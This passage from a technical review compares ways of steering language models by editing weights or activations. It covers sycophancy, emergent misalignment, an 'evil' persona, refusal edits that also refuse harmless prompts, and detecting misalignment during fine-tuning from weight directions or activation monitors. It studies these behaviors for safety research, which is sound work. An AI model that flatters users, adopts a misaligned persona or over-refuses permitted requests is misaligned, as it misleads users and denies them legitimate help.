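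Whether $w$ reverses around $\theta_0$ therefore depends on how nearly linear the model is over that distance. Fierro and Roger attribute the method's success to fine-tuning changing the weights so little that the changes behave roughly linearly. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) partly supports this intuition. It replaced fine-tuned image models with linear approximations around their original weights. Adding task vectors then worked less well, so addition must benefit from nonlinear effects. Subtracting them worked better, which suggests that the same effects interfere with reversal. An adapter trained toward one pole and then flipped, as Cao and colleagues tried with DPO, is exposed to the same problem without the benefit of an opposite fine-tune.

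### When a weight edit equals a steering vector

A weight direction and a steering vector can sometimes have the same effect. The feed-forward part of a layer in most current models multiplies its input $h$ by two matrices, $W_g$ and $W_u$, combines the results into a longer vector $m$, and multiplies that by a third matrix, $W_d$. Adila and colleagues compared a small change $\Delta h$ to the input with small changes to the three matrices. The two match to first order when

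$$W_g\,\Delta h = \Delta W_g\, h \quad\text{and}\quad W_u\,\Delta h = \Delta W_u\, h$$

except for one term, $(\Delta W_d)\,m$, which only the weight change produces. Shifting the activations *after* the feed-forward part can supply that term as well.

All of these expressions contain $h$ or $m$, so the matching shift normally differs between inputs. A fixed steering vector can replace a weight edit only if the edit shifts every input in about the same way. Changing a layer's bias, the constant it adds to its output, shifts every input identically. Xu and colleagues point out that adding $\alpha v$ to the activations is the same operation as adding $\alpha v$ to the bias, so the match is exact at any strength.

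Adila and colleagues' results show roughly how much performance is lost by using a fixed vector. On six reasoning and question-answering tasks, small adapters that computed a shift from each activation came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. Fixed vectors, one per layer, fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, converted weight edits into fixed vectors directly. They measured how fast a layer's activation changes as the edit's coefficient leaves zero, then averaged this over many prompts $x_1, \dots, x_M$:

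$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\partial h(x_i, \alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha = 0}$$

The conversion loses accuracy because the true response curves as $\alpha$ grows, with an error bounded by a multiple of $\alpha^2$, and because the average ignores differences between prompts.

They tested it with LoRAs for three writing habits (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) on three models. The LoRAs produced the requested habits, alone or combined, in 78.2% of cases. Vectors derived from the same kind of LoRA did so in 42.6%, and CAA vectors in 27.4%. The LoRAs changed every layer while the vectors acted at only one, so the gap between them overstates how much is lost in the conversion. The lead over CAA is easier to interpret because both methods add a fixed vector at the same layer. That lead ranged from 31 points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B to under 6 on Gemma-4-E2B.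 The method used ordinary task vectors with no opposite fine-tune, so its advantage over CAA came from learning the behavior in the weights first.

### Sycophancy, misalignment and refusal

Fierro and Roger compared contrastive weight steering mainly with *persona vectors* (a form of difference-of-means steering) and with plain fine-tuning on the positive answers. They chose test questions unlike the training data.

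The sycophancy evaluation used questions further from the training set than those in earlier studies of activation steering. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. Changing the content matters because a model that drops its flattering phrases but still endorses a false claim is still sycophantic.

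They then tried to undo sycophancy that fine-tuning had introduced. The training problems asked for a greatest common divisor and included the user's guess, which was always right, so a model could do well by learning to agree with the user. In the test problems, the guess was always wrong. Weight steering again did better than activation steering, reducing the sycophancy while preserving the gains on the task.

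In the misalignment experiment, a model steered toward an "evil" persona answered multiple-choice questions with an ethical and an unethical option. When the model answered directly, weight steering carried over to these questions better than activation steering. When it reasoned in writing first, the results were surprisingly sensitive to the exact format. Its final answer also contradicted its reasoning more often under activation steering than under weight steering.

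In the refusal experiment, Fierro and Roger fine-tuned a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that it should never refuse. Such training can make a model less willing to refuse any request. To restore refusals, they used only a narrow set of flagrantly harmful requests, then tested the model on harmful questions worded like school mathematics. Weight steering restored refusals on these questions, but activation steering built from the same refusal data did not. Mixing the refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also generalized surprisingly far, so a developer who still controls the training run may not need either method.

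Fierro and Roger report that weight steering achieved more control on unfamiliar questions before general capabilities began to decline. But they measured capabilities with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could miss damage to open-ended writing or long reasoning.

Weight steering's advantage over persona vectors can't be attributed to subtracting a second fine-tune alone, because weight steering also learns by training, changes many matrices and responds differently to each input. Fierro and Roger also compared it with raw task vectors, activation steering at every layer and a contrastive edit to the biases alone. The comparison with raw task vectors is the most relevant to cancellation, but they emphasize the advantage over activation steering. They call their results a lower bound on what weight steering can do, since they barely tuned it. They also tested only one method of activation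 steering, and no method that steers *during* fine-tuning to keep a trait from developing.

### An outside test on refusal

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, used contrastive weight steering as a baseline, restricted to the output matrices of the feed-forward layers ($W_d$ above). They fine-tuned one copy of each model to refuse harmful prompts and another to comply with the same prompts, then added the difference to the original. They tuned every method to refuse a similar share of harmful requests, so that the refusals of *harmless* prompts would show the side effects. For prompts about crime, the refusal rates were:

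| Model | Activation steering, harmful | Activation steering, harmless | Weight steering, harmful | Weight steering, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 25.0% | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.4% | 48.6% | 84.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.2% | 47.2% | 87.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.2% | 49.6% | 77.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.0% | 22.2% | 71.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.2% | 68.0% | 83.0% | 3.0% |

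Averaged over the six models, the two methods produced almost the same refusal rate on harmful prompts (81.4% and 81.6%), but the models refused 43.4% of harmless prompts with activation steering and 9.4% with weight steering. The comparison favors weight steering in one respect, because it used a separate edit for each category of harm, while activation steering used one general refusal vector for all of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, with an activation method that steers only when a classifier flags the prompt, the model refused 1.8% of harmless prompts and 81.8% of harmful ones, but the method's results were erratic on other models. All of these results come from a single training seed.

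The algebra predicts some refusal of harmless prompts. Both copies were trained only on harmful prompts, so nothing in the data distinguished "refuse harmful requests" from "refuse everything", and the subtraction keeps both tendencies.

Choosing which weights to edit sometimes helped. When Kasliwal and colleagues limited the edit to the parts of those matrices that most affected refusal, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless prompts in the crime test fell from 15.4% to 2.6%, and its refusals of harmful prompts also fell slightly. But for sexual content, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3.8% to 7.2%. An edit with a full LoRA, closer to what Fierro and Roger used, did worse than the restricted version on both models that Kasliwal and colleagues studied most closely.

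### Monitoring fine-tuning through the weights

A direction in weight space can also serve as a detector. Fierro and Roger applied it to *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. If $\tau$ is the change in weights from some fine-tuning run and $w$ is the "evil" direction, they computed

$$\cos(\tau, w) = \frac{\tau \cdot w}{\lVert\tau\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

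They built $w$ in two ways, from answers to personality questions and from other fine-tuning runs known to cause emergent misalignment. Except in a few cases they call weird, runs on misaligning data had a higher cosine than control runs. LoRA worked better here than full fine-tuning.

Subtracting the opposite fine-tune should help with detection for the same reason as with steering. Sun and colleagues' ten personality vectors all overlapped with one another, so an ordinary "evil" task vector would probably overlap with many harmless fine-tunes on dialogue too. The contrastive vector contains less of the drift these fine-tunes share, so it should overlap with them less.

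The choice of direction seems to matter a great deal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a gradient instead of a difference between trained models. This gradient is the direction from the original weights that most quickly makes misaligned answers more likely. Three updates that had made models broadly misaligned had cosines of only 0.0028 to 0.0037 with it, lower than the cosine for a single training step on harmless chat. This is compatible with Fierro and Roger's result, because their vector connects the ends of two complete fine-tunes. But it suggests that the gradient at the original weights poorly predicts where a long training run will go, which should also limit confidence in first-order arguments about steering.

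Monitoring activations is the obvious alternative. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters drifted along seven activation directions. On 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets, the monitors missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. In a further test, harmless fine-tuning also caused substantial drift, and distinguishing it from dangerous fine-tuning required the whole pattern across the seven directions. A single cosine with an "evil" vector does not provide such a pattern, and Fierro and Roger doubt that one possibly unreliable number would give developers much to act on.

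Monitoring weights doesn't require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaves, so it could in principle flag a trait that stays hidden throughout testing and appears only in deployment. But Fierro and Roger build their directions from misbehavior that people can recognize, and subtler misbehavior may correspond to a different direction. They also expect the method to miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning at run time, if training has not pushed the weights toward a misaligned persona.

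## AntiPaSTO: rewarding opposite shifts in hidden states

Contrastive weight steering needs two fine-tuning runs and a set of written answers for each. AntiPaSTO (Anti-Parallel Subspace Training for Ordered steering), which Clark developed mainly to steer honesty, trains one weight adapter under both signs and uses no written answers. Its loss compares hidden states (activations) and falls when coefficients of +1 and −1 shift them in opposite directions. On moral dilemmas very different from its training data, the adapter changed many more answers than prompting did. It also changed nearly half of the answers to control questions, which Clark included because honesty should not affect them.

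### Prompts that stop before the answer

The two prompts in a training pair differ only in the persona word, "honest" or "dishonest", and stop before any answer. If the model continued, it would name Paris as the capital of France after the honest prompt and Berlin after the dishonest one. Clark argues that if the continuations would differ, whatever selects between them must already be in the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token.

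This is nearly right, but later tokens can also attend directly to the persona word. Clark assumes for simplicity that the last token carries the whole signal, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

Leaving out the answers removes some confounds, because the paired prompts cannot differ in the answer's length, hedging or negation. But the persona words may differ in more than honesty. "You are dishonest" is an unusual thing to tell a model, and it may evoke associations with role-play or misconduct that "You are honest" does not.

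Clark's 800 pairs come from templates, so the only human input is the choice of the two words.

### A loss on the gap between two prompts

Let $D(\alpha)$ be the activation on the honest prompt minus the activation on the dishonest one when the adapter runs at coefficient $\alpha$. Without steering, this gap gives the reference axis:

$$d = D(0)$$

The loss then looks at how each sign changes the gap:

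$$\delta_+ = D(+1) - d, \qquad \delta_- = D(-1) - d$$

Its main term is the product of two cosines,

$$\cos(\delta_+, d)\,\cos(\delta_-, d)$$

which is −1 when one sign widens the gap along the axis and the other narrows it. It is positive when both signs do the same thing.

These shifts are changes in a *difference*, so anything the adapter does equally to both prompts cancels out. Suppose honesty is a single coordinate, with the honest prompt at 1, the dishonest prompt at −1 and a plain question at 0. With $\alpha$ set to 1 or −1, a steering vector that adds $0.5\alpha$ everywhere moves the plain question to 0.5 or −0.5, which is what a user wants. But the gap between the two prompts stays at 2, so the vector earns no reward under the loss. An adapter that multiplies the coordinate by $1 + 0.5\alpha$ leaves the plain question at 0, yet it gets a perfect score because it changes the gap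 to 3 or 1.

In real activations, a plain question may not lie halfway between the two personas, and an adapter that changes many layers will probably both alter the model's sensitivity to the persona word and steer its response to a plain question. Still, the projection loss by itself rewards the change in sensitivity, which is different from steering a plain question. Another drawback of the cancellation is that the loss neither rewards nor penalizes an adapter for making the model more agreeable after both prompts.

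The loss does respond to even effects, but only up to a point. Along the axis, write the two shifts as $o + e$ and $-o + e$, where $o$ is the odd part and $e$ the even part. Their product is

$$(o + e)(-o + e) = e^2 - o^2$$

which is negative whenever the odd part is the larger one. Cosines ignore length, however. Shifts of 3 and −0.1 have cosines of 1 and −1, exactly like shifts of 3 and −3, although the odd part is then 1.55 and the even part 1.45. The loss therefore requires the two signs to push in opposite directions, but not equally hard.

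### Staying inside a subspace

An adapter could also satisfy the cosines while changing the gap in many other ways. To discourage this, Clark computes the cosines inside a small subspace, by default of eight dimensions, and multiplies their product by

$$\frac{\lVert P\delta_+\rVert\,\lVert P\delta_-\rVert}{\lVert\delta_+\rVert\,\lVert\delta_-\rVert}$$

where $P$ projects a shift onto the subspace. If each shift has 3 units inside the subspace and 4 units outside, its full length is 5 and this factor is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The best possible score is then −0.36 instead of −1.

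The subspace is the overlap of three sets of directions:

- those along which the honest and dishonest prompts differ most;
- those that the middle layers write to, but that neither the later layers nor the output use;
- those that the adapted matrices are able to write to.

The middle condition is based on the hypothesis that the model computes something relevant to honesty and then discards it before answering. Clark also gives more weight to dimensions where the difference between the +1 and −1 settings is large relative to the variation between pairs.

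This term is the closest AntiPaSTO comes to penalizing off-target effects directly, which DPO-style losses don't do. But it penalizes only changes in the gap. If the adapter moves both activations ten units in the same direction outside the subspace, $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ stay at zero and the penalty does not increase.

### Constraints on coherence and order

Two further terms act on the model's predictions instead of its activations. Both are zero as long as the adapter stays within their limits.

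The coherence constraint limits how much probability steering may move at each token. Clark measures this by *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the whole vocabulary. The adapter can move up to

$$0.3\sqrt{H + 0.1}$$

without a penalty, where $H$ is the entropy of the original model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Beyond that limit the penalty rises steeply, and Clark combines the tokens in a way that lets a single very bad one dominate. When the model is certain of the next token, the limit is about 0.09. When it is torn 60 to 40 between two answers, the limit is 0.26.

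This penalty would rise if damage made both answers less likely, whereas BiPO's loss would stay the same. The penalty offers much less protection against off-target effects. An answer's probability can fall from 60% to 34% without exceeding the penalty's limit, so the model may switch answers on any close question, whatever the subject.

Clark also derives guarantees for longer texts from these limits, but they are weak. One bounds the chance that a steered text departs from the original by adding up the limits for all its tokens. Even at the smallest limit, the sum passes 1 after 11 tokens, and from then on the bound is uninformative. A bound on perplexity assumes that a small total variation means small changes in log-probability, which is false for rare tokens. A token that falls from 1% to one in a million adds less than 0.01 to the total variation, but its log-probability drops by 9.2.

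The ordering constraint requires the difference in log-likelihood between the honest and dishonest members of a pair to rise under one sign and fall under the other, by a margin that grows with the model's uncertainty. As before, the odd part must exceed the even part, but here the requirement applies to likelihoods, as in BiPO. The constraint may well be what turns a change in the gap into steering, but it also makes training fragile. Clark leaves it off for the first half of training, and without that delay the main score fell from about 15 to below 1.

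### A rotation that undoes itself

The adapter changes the matrices that write to the residual stream from attention and feed-forward layers. It starts from the *singular value decomposition* (SVD) of each matrix, which splits the matrix into input directions $V$, a gain for each of them in $S$, and output directions $U$. Clark takes a limited number of these directions, 128 by default, and leaves the rest of the matrix, $W_{\text{res}}$, alone. The new matrix is

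$$U\,(S + \alpha\,\Delta S)\,R(\alpha)\,V^{\top} + W_{\text{res}}$$

Training learns the gain changes $\Delta S$ and a rotation $R(\alpha)$ of the input directions. The rotation has the form

$$R(\alpha) = \left(I - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}A\right)\left(I + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}A\right)^{-1}$$

where $A$ is a matrix that changes sign when transposed. This form guarantees that $R(-\alpha)$ is the inverse of $R(\alpha)$: if +1 turns a direction by 20 degrees, −1 turns it back by 20 degrees.

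Flipping the sign inverts the rotation, but it doesn't exactly reverse the effect on the output. Suppose an input of length 1 along one direction is rotated by 60 degrees, the default maximum. The component along the original direction falls to 0.5 under either sign, and a new component of +0.87 or −0.87 appears at right angles. The new component reverses with the sign, but the loss of half the original component is an even effect, meaning that it is the same for both signs. At 10 degrees, the loss is only 0.015 and the new component is ±0.17, so small rotations reverse almost perfectly. Clark points out that the terms in $\alpha^2$ break the symmetry, and limits the angle for this reason. The changes to the gains add another even term when multiplied by the rotation, and an adapter that spans dozens of matrices adds more.

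Clark tried LoRA and five of its relatives before settling on rotations. Each either failed to learn or lowered the loss without steering the model, and Clark takes this as a sign that changing weights directly is the wrong approach. That conclusion seems too strong, because Concept Sliders got reversible control from LoRAs trained under both signs, and contrastive weight steering got it by subtracting one fine-tune from another. The failures may come from combining LoRA with this particular loss.

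### Deciding which sign means honest

The training objective does not determine whether +1 makes the model more honest or less, because swapping $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ leaves the product of the cosines unchanged and the ordering constraint accepts either order. The random start of the run determines which order the adapter learns. Clark therefore tests the finished adapter on a small validation set and labels the signs accordingly. Contrast-consistent search has a similar ambiguity, since it does not identify which of its two groups of statements is true.

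Clark could have fixed the sign by rewarding a wider gap at +1 and a narrower one at −1. As the one-coordinate example shows, that would have revealed little about how the model answers plain questions, so a check of actual behavior would still be necessary. The check needs only a few examples, but their honest answers must be known, so the method is label-free only up to this point.

Calibration assumes that the two signs have opposite effects, but a sample that Clark chose to illustrate smooth control casts some doubt on this. OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, had to decide whether to tell its boss a white lie about being late for work. The log-odds of lying were 0.625 without steering, 1.125 when steered toward honesty and 1.000 when steered toward dishonesty. Clark describes these changes as monotonic, but both signs made the lie more likely. The even part of the change is 0.44,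 while the odd part is only 0.06 and in the wrong direction. This is a single question, and Clark says its effects are subtler than the overall results.

### Transfer to moral dilemmas

The main test used DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 moral dilemmas with labels for the values that support or oppose each action. In one, a project manager notices a colleague using company resources for a private project and has to decide whether to report it. Honesty is a reason to report it, and avoiding conflict is a reason not to. The model answers yes or no at coefficients of −1, 0 and +1. This is a demanding test of transfer because the training templates contain nothing like these situations.

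Clark summarizes the results in a score called *Steering F1*. Let $n$ be the share of honesty-related answers that flip in the intended direction minus the share that flip the wrong way, with a minimum of zero. Let $a$ be the share of control answers that flip in either direction. Precision is $n/(n + a)$, recall is $n$, and their harmonic mean is

$$\frac{2n}{1 + n + a}$$

Clark also gives more weight to flips of answers the model was confident about, corrects for probability mass, and multiplies the result by 100.

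On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, with a standard deviation of 5.3 between training runs. A simple prompt that told the model to be honest or dishonest scored 4.5. The May 2026 version of the paper also includes an engineered prompt, which scored 13.0. AntiPaSTO's score was thus 6.9 times that of the simple prompt and 2.4 times that of the engineered one. A steering vector that Clark computed by subtraction scored zero, but it flipped no answers of any kind, which would also happen if the coefficient were too small.

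In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Clark reports that AntiPaSTO also beat prompting on five of six value axes. Steering sometimes worked where the model refused a persona prompt, though Clark calls the evidence for this preliminary.

### Control questions moved as well

The control set has 40 questions about things like mathematics and favorite colors. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO flipped 29.9% of the honesty-related answers in the intended direction and 47.0% of the control answers. The simple prompt flipped 10.0% and 13.4%. With only 40 questions, a rate of 47% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference between the methods.

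Steering F1 does not show most of this. Wrong-way flips were 1.9% for AntiPaSTO and 1.3% for the prompt, so $n$ is 0.280 and 0.087, respectively. The two methods are about equally specific, with an unweighted precision of 0.37 for AntiPaSTO and 0.39 for the prompt. AntiPaSTO scores higher because it flips more answers, and because it flips answers that the model was more confident in. Without the weighting and the correction, the formula gives 32 for AntiPaSTO and 14 for the prompt, a ratio of a little more than two.

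At $n = 0.28$, the same formula gives 44 if no control answer flips and 25 if all of them do, so even an adapter with no specificity would have scored well above both prompts. Steering F1 therefore mostly measures strength, and comparing the raw flip rates is more informative.

Raw flip rates have a weakness too. A model may have no real preference between blue and red, and then the slightest push is enough to flip its answer. A high control rate could simply mean that the control questions were close calls. The log-odds avoid this problem, since they show how far each answer moved and not only whether it crossed the middle. Clark gives them for one run on OLMo-3-7B-Think:

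| Questions | Coefficient −1 | No steering | Coefficient +1 | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Arbitrary preferences | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Answers to math questions shifted slightly more than answers to honesty questions, and answers about arbitrary preferences shifted twice as much. Flipping the sign reversed all three shifts. An adapter can therefore pass every reversibility test in the loss and still affect answers to unrelated questions at least as much as those it targets.

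Clark says AntiPaSTO targets strategic deception on morally charged topics, not compulsive lying. A dishonest person might well lie about a favorite color, but Clark wants the method to leave answers to such control questions alone, and counts any change in them as an error.

The training data don't contain this distinction. They pair the word "dishonest" with ordinary questions, and in Clark's own example the dishonest continuation gets the capital of France wrong. An adapter trained on such pairs can be expected to learn dishonesty in general, so some of the movement in mathematics may be the intended behavior spreading further than Clark wanted. The refusal edits of Kasliwal and colleagues similarly spread too far. But lying doesn't explain the change in preferences very well, because they moved by 1.2 under *honest* steering and by only 0.4 under dishonest steering. A general pull toward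 "yes", or toward whichever option comes first, seems more likely. If the adapter produced such a pull equally after both persona prompts, the projection loss could not have detected it.

The pattern holds across model sizes. These are the raw flip rates for AntiPaSTO and the simple prompt, where "right" and "wrong" refer to honesty-related answers:

| Model | AntiPaSTO, right | AntiPaSTO, wrong | AntiPaSTO, control | Prompt, right | Prompt, wrong | Prompt, control |
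|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 42.9% | 4.6% | 19.9% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.3% | 0.8% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 23.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 8.4% | 67.9% | 33.9% | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2% | 3.0% | 19.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3% | 9.4% | 45.3% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.0% | 50.6% | 31.5% | 20.7% | 34.2% |

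AntiPaSTO flipped a larger share of control answers than of honesty-related ones on every model here except the smallest. Its main strength is that it rarely shifted honesty in the wrong direction, while simple prompts on several models did so almost as often as they shifted it in the right one. The prompts did not reliably flip fewer control answers than AntiPaSTO, and on Qwen3-4B they flipped 73.3% of them.

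The vector computed by subtraction did work on Qwen3-4B, so the two methods can also be compared there at nearly equal strength. It flipped 12.0% of honesty-related answers the right way and 1.5% the wrong way, a net effect of 10.5 points compared with 10.2 for AntiPaSTO. It flipped 11.1% of the control answers, compared with 19.2% for AntiPaSTO, but that difference is only about three questions out of 40 and could easily be chance. The match was not complete, because AntiPaSTO was better at changing answers the model gave with high confidence. Still, this is the only model on which the two methods had similar effects, and the results provide no evidence that training under both signs made the direction more specific.

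### The missing one-sign version

Clark tested the parts of the method in a separate set of runs, in which the full version scored 21.4 with a standard deviation of 5.5. Weighting the subspace dimensions added 7.2 points and reduced the range between runs from 22.7 points to 4.7. Learning only the gains, without a rotation, worked to some extent. Keeping the SVD directions fixed and learning nothing was 89% worse. The full method scored almost 10 points less in these runs than its headline result of 31.2, so differences of 5 or 10 points between variants are hard to interpret.

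None of the variants trains with only one sign. Such a version would be easy to build. It would reward alignment between $\delta_+$ and the axis, keep the subspace penalty and the coherence constraint, and run the trained adapter at both +1 and −1. It might do rather well, since vectors trained under one sign still reversed most of the way in the BiPO ablation on Llama. Clark tried DPO and similar losses on the activations, found that the outputs collapsed, and thinks this was partly because the losses pushed in only one direction. But those losses also had no coherence constraint, which could explain the collapse by itself.

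Results also vary between random seeds, typically with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points over three runs. In many runs, one direction of steering damaged the text sooner than the other. Clark looked for a stable cause, such as resistance to dishonesty in the model, in about 500 runs on several models, but only 8% of questions leaned the same way from seed to seed. Clark considers this good news because better initialization could fix an accident of training more easily than a fixed property of the model. The imbalance also shows that rewarding opposite shifts did not reliably produce balanced ones, as expected from a loss that ignores their lengths.

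Above 4 billion parameters, the default settings often failed outright. The results for the three largest models in the table are the best of several exploratory runs, and most random starts on these models did not work. AntiPaSTO's best run scored 43.9 on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 17.2 for the simple prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored only 9.4, compared with 19.9 for the prompt. Training an adapter for a model of up to 4 billion parameters takes about an hour on one A100, so trying several seeds is practical, but choosing among them requires labeled examples.

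The model's further training also matters. OLMo-3-7B-Think, the model in the log-odds table, scored 6.4, while its sibling trained for chat and safety scored 0.3. Clark suspects that safety training adds filters near the output. These low scores are hard to interpret because Clark did not test the adapters on new prompts of the kind they had trained on. An adapter may have failed to learn honesty, or learned it but failed to apply it to moral dilemmas.

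## Are the resulting axes cleaner or more monosemantic?

The AntiPaSTO adapter Clark trained is reversible but also shifts answers to unrelated questions, so whether it is clean depends on the definition. Claims that one steering method is cleaner than another usually rest on one of five properties, and a method can have some of these without the others.

### Five tests and what they miss

In the plainest sense, a clean axis has few off-target effects. Testing for these requires scoring a range of other behaviors and comparing methods at matched strength. The test misses any behavior that nobody scores or that the prompts don't elicit, such as flattery in a set of coding questions. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of prompts, including angry complaints and borderline harmful requests. In their data, the behavior they scored explained 34–49% of the variation in the size of side effects,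 while the behavior they steered explained only 5–15%. Some behaviors change whichever behavior is steered, so a vector will look cleaner if the test leaves them out.

Testing whether the target behavior reverses when the sign changes is easy because it requires measuring only that behavior. But this test can't detect a confound that reverses along with the target, as answer length often does.

A direction is stable if different training data or random seeds produce the same one. Stability doesn't show that the direction isolates the behavior, because a confound that runs through the whole dataset, like negation in TruthfulQA, is just as stable. Instability is also hard to interpret, since Braun's vectors from different prompt formats pointed in quite different directions but steered about equally well.

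Another possible test of monosemanticity is to write the vector as a sum of SAE features and count them. The count depends on which SAE is used, because a concept that takes up one feature in a small SAE may take up several in a large one. A confound with its own feature also adds only one to the count, however badly it affects the model.

Finally, a clean direction should transfer to tasks unlike its training data. Testing for transfer identifies vectors that capture only patterns specific to one dataset, but it doesn't rule out broad confounds. For example, a vector that makes a model agree with everyone will raise sycophancy scores on any subject.

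The table shows the measured results for each method, with the baseline after "vs." A dash means no clear result is available. YaPO and CAS-BiPO are sparse successors of BiPO.

| Method | Off-target effects | Reversal | Stability | SAE features | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 67 behaviors, vs. random vectors | Seven behaviors, vs. other recipes | Data subsets and prompt formats | One vector, vs. a zero vector | Between two subjects, vs. its own subject |
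| Concept Sliders | Change to the image, vs. two other image-trained methods | Text sliders only | – | – | – |
| BiPO | Benchmarks, vs. one-sided DPO | Persona scores, vs. one-sided DPO | Scores over three seeds | – | TruthfulQA to HaluEval, vs. no steering |
| RePS | MMLU, vs. no steering | Suppressing concepts, vs. likelihood training | – | – | – |
| CDAS | MMLU and TruthfulQA, vs. RePS | Refusal in both directions, vs. RePS | – | – | An unseen backdoor trigger |
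| Contrastive weight steering | Refusal of harmless prompts, vs. activation steering | – | – | – | Unfamiliar questions, vs. activation steering |
| AntiPaSTO | 40 control questions, vs. prompting | Moral dilemmas, vs. prompting | Scores over three seeds | – | Moral dilemmas, vs. prompting |
| YaPO | MMLU, vs. BiPO | – | Training curves, vs. BiPO | – | – |
| CAS-BiPO | – | Persona scores, vs. BiPO | Scores over three seeds | – | – |

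BiPO is the only method for which anyone has compared training with and without the second sign, and the two comparisons gave different results. For the other methods, the baseline differs from the sign-flipped version in several ways at once. Some of the best off-target results can also be explained by something other than the sign. In the age slider, for example, preservation concepts kept race and gender steady.

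### What a wider battery finds

Most of the off-target tests in the table rely on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) found that such tests miss much of what steering changes. The study steered Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward producing harmful content, hallucinating less or showing less bias, then scored each steered model on the behaviors not targeted. These included ten that were never steered, among them sycophancy, political views, moral judgment and the model's tendency to describe itself as human.

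Scores on factual and reasoning tests changed relatively little for most combinations of model, method and target. Sycophancy and self-descriptions changed more, and the three targets also affected one another. A method that leaves MMLU scores intact, as BiPO did at moderate strength, may therefore still change how the model treats its users. For example, the warmth vector of Kirk and colleagues also raised sycophancy.

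Siu and colleagues compared five methods. Their results show how closely side effects follow strength, but not whether training under both signs helps, because none of the methods trains a vector. They measured strength as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, so raising a score from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. Deleting the difference-of-means direction from the activations had the largest effect on the targets and also the largest side effects. A variant that sets the direction to a typical level instead of zero was somewhat weaker but had notably smaller side effects. Vectors from PCA generally had weak effects on the targets and weak side effects.

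The best trade-offs between steering strength and side effects usually came from choosing when to steer. A gate compared each prompt's activations with a reference vector and turned steering on only for prompts that resembled the target. This often reduced side effects substantially while weakening steering only slightly, without changing how the methods compute a direction. Bao and colleagues saw a similar result when they steered only four tokens of the prompt. A comparison of two training losses should hold such choices fixed, because otherwise they may explain a cleaner result that seems to come from the loss.

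The data from Ong and colleagues bear more directly on sign flips. They applied each difference-of-means vector at five coefficients ranging from negative to positive, and fitted a straight line to each behavior's score. When they tested for curvature, they rejected the straight line in 12–23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and the curvature was small. So most of the side effects they detected reverse with the sign. This is a problem for sign-flipped preference training, because a two-sided DPO loss discourages only the part of an effect on the margin that does not reverse.

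Their method, however, misses side effects where a behavior rises equally under both signs, because the fitted line is then flat. They ran the curvature test only on pairs of behaviors with a significant slope, so it doesn't catch these effects either. These even side effects could be more common than the numbers suggest, and they are the ones that sign-flipped training might reduce.

Side effects also depend on which of the two behaviors is steered and which is measured. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs, as they did here. The angle between two vectors is the same whichever comes first, so it can't be used to predict this asymmetry. Making two steering vectors orthogonal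 doesn't guarantee that their behaviors will stop interfering with each other.

### A reversible axis can be two features

Suppose a model has one feature for telling the truth and another for lying, each with a strength of zero or more. On some question the truth feature $H$ starts at 0.5 and the lying feature $L$ at 0. A steering vector raises $H$ and lowers $L$ by equal amounts, and a judge scores honesty as $H - L$. If later layers treat negative strengths as zero, the results are:

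| Coefficient | $H$ | $L$ | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The vector is a difference of two features, so it isn't monosemantic. Adding it works entirely through the truth feature, while subtracting it works mostly through the lying feature. It still looks like an almost perfectly reversible axis, because the score rises by 2 in one direction and falls by 2.5 in the other.

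Neither the difference of means nor a two-sided DPO loss discourages a vector that mixes two features. If the honest answers activate $H$ and the dishonest ones activate $L$, subtracting the averages gives a vector that combines both. The DPO loss depends on how well the vector separates the two answers, and using both features separates them better than using one. Training the vector to work in both directions may even make the mixture more likely, because lowering a truth feature to zero need not produce lies.

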